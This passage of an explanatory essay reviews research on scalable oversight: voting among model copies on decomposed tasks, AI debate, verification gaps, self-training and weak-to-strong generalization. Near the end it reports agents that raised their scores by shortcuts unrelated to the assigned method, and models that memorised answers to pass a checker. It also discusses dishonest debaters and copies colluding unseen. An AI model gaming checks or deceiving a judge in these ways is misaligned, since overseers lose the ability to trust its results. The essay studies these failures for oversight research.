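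pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For the adding example, with p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead needed to win (k) | Chance that one addition is right | Chance that all 1,023 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A lead of three takes about three votes per addition on average, because the copies nearly always agree. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of additions, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per addition. For a million additions, a lead of four gives about a 99% chance of getting every one right.

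The copies have to vote on each small step for this to work. If they voted only on the final total, they would need about 29,000 attempts on average to get it right even once. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers. Besides making problems easier, decomposition lets the copies catch errors before they spread.

Voting works only if the copies' errors are independent and the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose that for one addition, the copies are right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong total. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. Since the final sum is right only if every addition is, this one step is likely to make it wrong.

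Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If H has a misconception, every copy of H has it too. As with the Go network's extra running time, adding votes only makes the team more consistent in giving the answers its copies already tend to give.

### Experiments with decomposed tasks

The first experiments on decomposition used people. Ought, a research organisation, studied "factored cognition", in which each member of a group works briefly on a small piece of a hard problem. A typical question was whether people who didn't know the material in a maths textbook could solve one of its problems if each had only fifteen minutes. Researchers can now use language models instead of people, which makes much longer tasks practical.

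Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

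The system made a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, for every vote on every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. An answer won once it led by three votes. The system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

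The result is strong evidence that compounding errors needn't limit the length of a task. But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the model's copies only had to carry out a known method. Yudkowsky's agents do much the same when they operate a Turing machine, and he never doubted that limited agents could do that. The researchers also did no distillation, so GPT-4.1 mini was no better at the puzzle afterwards.

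Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and not insight. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this way, or for which finding the split would take too much computation. In preliminary experiments, they had models propose ways to split a task and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, though this is another task with a well-known method.

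They also see a safety benefit in giving each copy a narrow job, because developers can limit the information each copy receives and copies have less opportunity to collude. But Yudkowsky worries that, with such limited information, no copy could detect what the whole system is doing.

Even in this puzzle, the errors weren't fully independent. In a sample of 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, but over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected from independent errors. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

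In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a much shorter puzzle where the same kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n checkers must swap places along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy, made a separate call for each move, and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, in 16% with n = 12, and in none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

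Voting failed in Checkers Jumping because of a few hard moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to twelve disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, so voting usually chose the wrong answer on those moves. It typically lost count when copying a long row of identical checkers. Each call had all the information it needed, so the errors came from a weakness that the copies shared.

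The length of the task mattered less than whether it included such a move. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with n = 14, failed in every run with n = 15, and succeeded in 96% of runs with n = 16. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that a team of models would make fewer shared mistakes.

Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard moves by splitting the task less finely. When the votes on a move disagree, their method has the model predict eight moves at a time, both from the current position and from the one before. It then takes a vote among the overlapping predictions. On its hardest move with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 13, though it used nearly five times as many tokens as with plain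 voting.

This makes the impoverished overseer look less promising. Smaller pieces help the team find random errors and may make the overseer harder to mislead, but they can also remove the context that a model needs to avoid a consistent error. The best size therefore has to be found by experiment, and it may differ between models.

Practical tasks are rarely as regular as these puzzles. The same strategy stays correct throughout the Towers of Hanoi, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that plans go out of date during long tasks and that agents may revise them based on faulty observations. The paper also contrasts the million-step result with Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps for software tasks, which it cites as evidence that simpler control can be preferable.

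*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific work in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment revealed what their reasoning had missed. The computer-use agents noticed their errors but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. Unlike Yudkowsky's Go network, the software agents had a source outside the model that could show them when they were wrong.

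## Whether an overseer must be able to do a task to judge it

A failed test can show a software agent its mistake, even though the test can't write software. The second premise of the argument for a ceiling is that an overseer can't give a correct signal on a task beyond its own ability, so feedback like this shouldn't work in general.

A proof checker is the clearest example of an overseer that can judge a task it cannot do. It is a program that tests whether each line of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier lines by a fixed list of rules. It has no method for choosing which line to write next, so it cannot find proofs, but it can supervise a model that finds them. The model makes many attempts to prove a theorem, the checker accepts the valid ones, and developers train the model to produce more like them.

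A proof checker can check a proof in one pass. In principle, it could also find proofs by testing every possible string of symbols until one passed. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ possible 100-symbol strings, so the search would never finish in practice. Whether a task is beyond an overseer therefore depends on the time available, as with H and the list of a billion numbers.

The model must succeed occasionally to learn from the checker. If none of a thousand attempts is valid, the checker rejects them all, and the model learns nothing about which came closest. Training can then stall because of the model's limited ability, not the overseer's.

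An overseer can check a formal proof without being able to find it, so a prover can become far better than its overseer at finding proofs while the overseer can still judge each one. For formal proofs, then, the overseer's limits at finding proofs are no reason to think the method can't produce superhuman systems. However, the overseer judges only whether a proof is valid. Someone has to translate the original question into the formal language, and if the translation is wrong, a checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

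### Judging a debate

Most tasks have no such program. A novice at Go, for example, can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score. The paper proposes training models to debate questions in ordinary language in the same way, with a human judge choosing the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

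To find out how much a debate could add, they replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What the judge can settle depends on what it gets to see:

| The judge sees | Problems it can settle | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Supervised learning |
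| The question and one piece of evidence from a model | NP: problems where a "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Reinforcement learning |
| A debate with polynomially many turns, played optimally | PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Games between models |

The proof checker belongs in the second row. Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, but nearly all computer scientists believe they do. If they are right, a judge that watches a debate can settle far harder questions than it could alone.

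Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024. The true number is 172, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. Alice must also give a count for each half, and because her two counts have to add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

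The judge never learns how to count primes efficiently and tests only one number instead of 1,024. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred splits replace more than 10³⁰ tests. The procedure resembles the adding example, except that the judge follows one branch of the tree instead of having copies work through all of it.

### What the debate result leaves out

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, which may take an enormous amount of computation for a large range. If he guesses wrong, Alice wins with a false answer.

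In the original debate framework, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can always succeed by simulating a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who simulates exponentially many. Their protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, whereas the original method for checking a long simulation works only if every step has one definite outcome.

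An honest debater may also know the truth but be unable to show it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. The dishonest debater builds a long, complicated argument, and the honest one can't find a short, simple rebuttal. Bob's position is easier in the prime example because if the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and he can point to it.

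The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that applies its rule perfectly, while people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues think debate works well above some level of judging skill, and they consider it an open question whether people reach that level. They call their complexity-theory results "analogies only".

They are more hopeful about judges who don't understand the subject. Suppose the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. They can narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what all the terms mean. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about agents who have never learned calculus. Someone who couldn't invent or explain a method might still settle a dispute about one step of it, if the debaters can find the right step.

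The paper also includes a small experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. The network then judged between two debaters who could see the whole image. Each debater named a different digit and revealed three pixels, and one of them was always honest. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total instead of six, the network was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images.

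The rules of the debate made a large difference. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

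This is good evidence that a judge can reach answers it would miss alone. However, the debaters' advantage was seeing more than the judge, which *AI safety via debate* treats as a substitute for thinking better. The researchers also decided which debater would be honest, and they used a search program with full access to the judge to choose the moves. The experiment therefore showed that honesty usually wins when both sides play well, but it did not test whether training would produce honest debaters.

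### The generation-verification gap

The cheapest judge available is often the model itself. Because this judge has the same training as the model it checks, whether it can help depends on how much better the model is at recognising good answers than at producing them.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. It is the average score of a model's answers after a verifier has selected among them, minus the average score before:

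gap(f, g) = J(f selected by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the verifier, and J is the average score. When a model checks its own work, f and g are the same. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and 55% of the answers that pass its own check are correct. The gap is then 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement on that question. If every question had these percentages, the relative gap would be 15/60, or 25%.

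Training can turn this gap into a lasting improvement. If the next model learns to reproduce the selected answers and its average score is at most ε below theirs, it improves on the current model by at least the gap minus ε. This requires the model's answers to vary in quality and the verifier to tend to rate better answers higher. The verifier can still be wrong about many individual answers. A signal that is right somewhat more often than chance can be enough, although the second premise requires a correct one.

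Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. For each problem, they sampled 128 answers and had the model check each answer once. They used models that had not been further trained as assistants, because that training might have affected the results.

For the smallest models, two Qwen models with half a billion parameters and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking, even though the models got some of the problems right. Larger models did better, especially when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, but some still had no positive gap when they only labeled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect". Under the better methods of checking, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

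The gap also disappeared for most models on information retrieval tasks and on reasoning tasks that required more planning or inference than the model could manage. The second premise would predict this for a model judging itself. Selection can't help if none of the answers is right, and a model that can't follow the necessary reasoning has trouble recognising it.

Even where there was a gap at first, it fell to roughly zero within a few rounds of training, equally fast for large and small models, while the answers became less varied. This makes sense because each round removes answers that the verifier rates poorly, leaving it less to choose between.

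Song and colleagues also let one model check another's answers. A better verifier increased the gap, and a better answering model reduced it. If the second result carries over to a human overseer, whose ability would stay the same while the model improved, the overseer's judgments would add less and less. Part of that decline would occur even with a perfect verifier, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

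### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how a model can gain from its own judgments without learning anything new. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. For each question, a fully sharpened model gives the answer with the highest self-reward, a score that comes entirely from the original model. This score could be a grade that the original model gives when asked to judge the answer, but in their theory it is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

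A model may not give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one word or part of a word at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A", ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "B", the model continues the same way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer.

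Finding the best complete answer can be extremely hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, but scoring a given answer is easy. In this example, ten samples would include the 36% answer about 99% of the time, and the model could identify it by comparing probabilities. Training on the selected answers would then teach the model to give that answer straight away. Huang and colleagues describe the benefit as computational, because training makes existing knowledge easier to use.

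"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" proves that a model can improve by training on the outputs it rates highest, provided it has enough "coverage", meaning it already gives good answers with reasonable probability. Under this condition, sampling several answers and training on the best ones is close to the most efficient method possible in the worst case. A form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work without coverage.

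Coverage matters because an overseer can pick a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one, just as a verifier can accept a valid proof only if the prover sometimes finds one. If only one answer in a million is good, fifty samples will almost never include a good one.

These theorems define a good answer as one with a high self-reward, so they can't show that it is also correct. Huang and colleagues therefore tested seven models on six tasks and found that confidence was a useful guide to correctness, at least on these tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often gave better results than having the model pick the most likely next word each time. On MATH, correct answers from the model Phi-3.5-mini tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. When they trained some of the models on their selected answers, much of the benefit carried over.

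### A model of how the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how far this kind of training can go. They treat one language model as both a "solver", which gives a single answer, and a "verifier", which chooses the best of several. For each role, they measure uncertainty, which is low when the model assigns its answers a high probability. Call the solver's uncertainty S and the verifier's V. Two equations describe how they change with training time t:

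dS/dt = −αE

dV/dt = −βE

E is a driving force that depends on the gap between S and V. Sun and colleagues approximate it as E = k(S − V) − b, where k and b are constants. The constants α and β determine how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and α is larger than β. A large gap therefore produces fast improvement, which narrows the gap and slows the improvement down. S and V both approach their limits exponentially, like a hot drink cooling to room temperature. The solver's limit is

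S∞ = (αV₀ − βS₀ + αb/k) / (α − β),

where S₀ and V₀ are the starting values.

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7, where lower is better, with α = 2 and b = 0. If the verifier never improves, β is 0, and the solver stops improving when it reaches the verifier's level, at (2 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.7. If β is 1, the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier, and its limit is (1.4 − 1.0) / 1 = 0.4. The gap closes once the solver has fallen by 0.6 and the verifier by 0.3.

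In this model, a fixed judge limits the solver to the judge's starting level, and a judge that improves along with the solver raises that limit. This matches the role of the fourth premise, that the overseer doesn't improve between rounds. If b is positive, the driving force reaches zero and training stops while the verifier is still ahead of the solver.

The equations are fitted to measurements, and nobody has derived them from how neural networks learn, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They trained Phi-4-mini on GSM8K and MATH for ten passes through the data, and exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. But many processes that slow down and level off would fit an exponential curve well, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism.

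The formula also gives strange results for some values. With β = 1.5 in the example above, the limit is −0.2, although uncertainty measured this way can't be negative. With β = 1, a solver that starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0 ends at 0.2 instead of 0.4, so the formula predicts that a solver that starts out worse will end up better. The formula may summarise a training run that has already begun, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much a new run could improve the solver.

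A limit on uncertainty isn't necessarily a limit on ability, because a model can become less uncertain by growing more confident in a wrong answer. In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, but the two had no significant relationship for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH.

The training improved accuracy on the problems the models trained on. Phi-4-mini went from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, this added about one percentage point for Phi-4-mini and three for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly lowered Llama's accuracy, but the smaller models' own training had already brought them close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%. Answers from another model seem to help mainly when they are clearly better than those the model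 selects itself.

### Self-judgment against true answers

A more direct test is to train the same model twice, once on its own judgments and once on the true answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) does this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave, since any other combination leads to a contradiction. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, so a puzzle with eight people has 256.

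The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and checked each answer 16 times. If at least 60% of the checks said an answer was correct, the researchers counted it as good, and if at least 60% said it was wrong, they counted it as bad. They then trained the model to prefer the good answers to the bad ones. In most experiments, the training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. The researchers also tried three more elaborate methods:

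- The model revised its answers in response to its own criticism.
- Training ran for up to three rounds on the same puzzles.
- A second stage of training used harder puzzles, with four or five people.

The table compares the results with those of training on true answers. Where the researchers tried several thresholds for counting an answer as good or bad, the one-round figures come from the best of the four.

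| Model and method | Before training | Own judgments | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, with revision | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy then harder puzzles | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
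| Qwen2.5 7B, one round | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 percentage points for the 4B model, but they compare every method with the 53.3% in the table, which took two stages of training. Comparing methods after the same amount of training gives a smaller gap of about six points after one round and between eight and nine after two stages. In both cases, training on the model's own judgments produced about 62% of the improvement that training on true answers did.

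The results varied widely between models. The 12B model with revision achieved 87% of the possible improvement, and Qwen only 16%. The 1B model got worse with three of the four thresholds, and someone without the true answers would have had trouble choosing the right threshold.

The 4B model improved even though it was a bad judge. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts were right only 55% of the time. If an accepted answer from this sample is paired with a rejected one for training, and exactly one of the two is correct, the accepted answer is the correct one about 60% of the time. Over many pairs, that is enough to move the model toward correct answers.

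After one round of training, the 4B model judged 72% of a sample of the same size correctly. The judge improved along with the solver, so β, in Sun and colleagues' terms, was above zero. The 1B model improved only from 51% to 57%. It initially rejected about two thirds of the correct answers, which left it few good examples to learn from.

Revision has a similar requirement. When the 4B model revised 100 answers once, it corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones. The 1B model spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

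The training with harder puzzles gives the best evidence for a weaker version of the second premise. The overseer didn't need to solve every puzzle reliably, but its judgments became less useful as the puzzles got harder. When the 4B model used its own judgments on the easy puzzles (two or three people) and then true answers on the harder ones (four or five), it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers throughout. When it used true answers first and its own judgments second, it reached at most 48.0%.

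These gains may largely come from sharpening, since Qi and colleagues found that training made correct answers more likely without noticeably increasing the number of puzzles the model could solve in 32 attempts. The 4B model improved less on a set of MATH problems, gaining 1.6 percentage points after training on a broad collection of reasoning problems, many of them without checkable answers. Qi and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, though they couldn't rule out that the training problems were too different from the test.

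How well a model judges also depends on its instructions. The larger Gemma 3 27B judged Knights and Knaves answers correctly about 68% of the time with instructions written for those puzzles, and 90% of the time with one set of general instructions. One measurement of a verifier's accuracy may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

### Recognising facts without recalling them

Checking an answer to a puzzle takes reasoning, but people can often recognise a fact they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied whether language models can do the same. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, so no model could have seen them before. Then they trained eight models from four families on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, confirm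 it, and reject a false version.

All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them, and for a time they could reliably judge answers they almost never produced. This gap usually closed with more training, though it never fully closed for one small model, Phi-4-mini. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

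Larger commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. For basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people give different scores for a game, one of them correct, and the model checks each score separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts both or neither.

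Models' performance depended heavily on how much their training data covered a subject. They did well on share prices, which many sources report, and badly on old lottery numbers, which few do. When the data covered a fact too little, they could neither produce nor verify it. More reasoning didn't close the gap, which makes sense because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that most models gained nothing from checking their own answers on information retrieval. But Song and colleagues measured whether selection improves a model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mainly tested answers that someone else supplied. If a model never comes up with the right score, being able to recognise it doesn't help in self-training, but the model could still usefully oversee another model that does come up with it.

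When facts change, a model may keep accepting the old answer as correct. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers to some of their invented facts and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. Similarly, on the weekly American music charts, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. An overseer with this problem could know the current answer and still reward a model for giving the outdated one.

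## Whether the trained model can go beyond its training signal

In experiments, models often outperform the labels they learned from. This contradicts the third premise of the argument for a ceiling, which is that a model trained on a flawed signal, such as one from an overseer that sometimes rewards outdated facts, can be no better than that signal. But a model can also get better at winning its overseer's approval without getting better at the task, and the overseer may be unable to tell the difference.

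### How a student can beat its teacher

The simplest way for a model to outperform its teacher is for the teacher's mistakes to cancel out, as with the overseer that gets a tenth of its sums wrong through random slips. Suppose 7 + 5 appears a hundred times in the training data, and the overseer answers 12 in ninety cases and various other numbers in the rest. A model trained on these answers learns to give 12 a probability of about 90%. If it always picks its most likely answer, it gets 7 + 5 right every time.

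Training on an overseer's answers works like taking a majority vote among copies of the overseer, so the model could learn the right answers even from a much less accurate overseer. If each answer is right only 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. Real training data rarely repeats a question that often, but errors can also average out across different questions that share a rule, such as addition.

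As with voting, consistent errors don't cancel. If the overseer always forgets to carry when adding, the model learns that as a rule, and more examples only make it copy the mistake more exactly.

A student may also know things that its teacher doesn't. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative but misreads sarcasm. A student that has already read millions of reviews may understand sarcasm, and the teacher's labels on the plainer reviews could be enough to show it what the task is. But the student may instead learn to predict the teacher's labels, including the errors on sarcasm, because that fits the training data even better.

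A model may find a method that the overseer's way of splitting the task would never produce. Discussions of iterated amplification give the example of predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would split the job into the steps of a simulation, and the model would have to learn every kind of step. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would first have to invent it. Both tasks would be much harder to learn than the prediction itself, which a network might make using a pattern that nobody has described. An unlimited tree of copies could run the simulation, but with distillation between rounds, training may fail on subquestions that the model can't learn to answer.

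The overseer could instead train a separate model on laboratory measurements and consult it in the next round. That would avoid the simulation, but the measurements are a second source of information, so it would violate the first premise (that everything comes from the overseer), not the third. To violate the third, the model would have to learn a pattern from the team's answers about simple molecules that also works for molecules the team can't handle. That kind of generalization leaves a gap in the induction behind the reassurance.

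### The 2023 experiments on weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human overseers. Their procedure at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on true answers, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on true answers, to estimate the best it could do.

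They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the task, and the ceiling is the score of the model trained on true answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The table gives the results of simply training on the weak labels.

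| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Choose between two answers on matters such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Give the best move in a position | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
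| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, so the third premise is false as a general rule. The size of the effect is less encouraging, because students recovered the least on reward modelling, the task closest to what overseers do in practice.

Two changes to the training helped in some cases. The first added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but sometimes made results worse when teacher and student were close in size.

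The second was bootstrapping, which Christiano had proposed in 2014. Burns and colleagues had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. In chess, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas it had levelled off when the smallest model taught the student directly. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks in preliminary tests, and not at all on reward modelling.

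The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. A student and a teacher often agreed on more questions than the teacher got right. If they agree on 80% of questions and the teacher is right on 70%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

With unlimited data, a student that only fit its teacher's labels would reproduce the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Something similar began to happen in the experiments. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then began to fall before it had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires the true answers.

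The setup may make the problem look easier than it will be for superhuman models. The students were trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, and the largest ones did nearly as well on many of the language tasks when simply shown five correct examples. Nobody has written comparable text at a superhuman level. Future models will also predict human behaviour very well, so human errors may be easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were for these students.

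### What later studies confirmed and what they changed

Later work supports the warning about too much training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the effect, even when the student had far more capacity than the teacher.

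This matters for iterated amplification, where a model may learn from very many of its team's answers. X never outperformed its team in the 2018 puzzles, but it started with no knowledge of its own. A pretrained model that stops training earlier has a better chance of outperforming its team.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 units and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 3, the student's error is at most 7. Without those assumptions, a student could disagree with its teacher by guessing at random, and so do worse than the teacher.

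Several explanations for the effect remain plausible. In some theories the student has more capacity than the teacher, in some its training is more heavily constrained, and in others its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains how weak labels could bring out what the student already knows. It analyses small two-layer networks and assumes that the strong one learned the relevant features in pretraining, so it can't show that this happens in large models.

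In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days looking for better methods and reached 0.97.

This suggests that the poor results on reward modelling in 2023 were due more to the training methods than to a fixed limit, though the models and data were different. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. Their second-best recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate on code. Training with a weak teacher therefore seems to require a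 student that can already do the task partly.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method gained only half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The method estimates where the teacher's labels are unreliable and relies more on the strong model's own predictions there, but in this trial their signal was too weak to correct much. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at this scale.

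The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true answers, an advantage that an overseer of superhuman models would lack. The student learned only from weak labels, but the agents used these scores to search for a way to train it.

A method that works without such a judge could also make bootstrapping more useful. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a filter to pick out the weak labels most likely to be right, trains the student on only those, and then makes the student the next teacher. The paper reports that gains compound from one student to the next. Unlike H in iterated amplification, the teacher in this chain changes completely at each step.

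### Passing the check without learning the task

Some of the agents in Anthropic's study raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong training. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was right, another agent ran the program against some tests. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but a weaker overseer might have rewarded them.

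The same can happen inside a single answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with weak supervision on maths, science and graph problems. In models that learned something transferable, the training reward climbed steadily for a long time. The models that failed had memorised answers. Their reward quickly reached its maximum, and the reasoning they gave didn't justify their correct answers. Training the models on written-out reasoning beforehand helped them learn something transferable, while training them on the same problems without the reasoning did not. An overseer that checks only the final answer would mark both kinds of model as correct.

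### Errors that the verifier can't see

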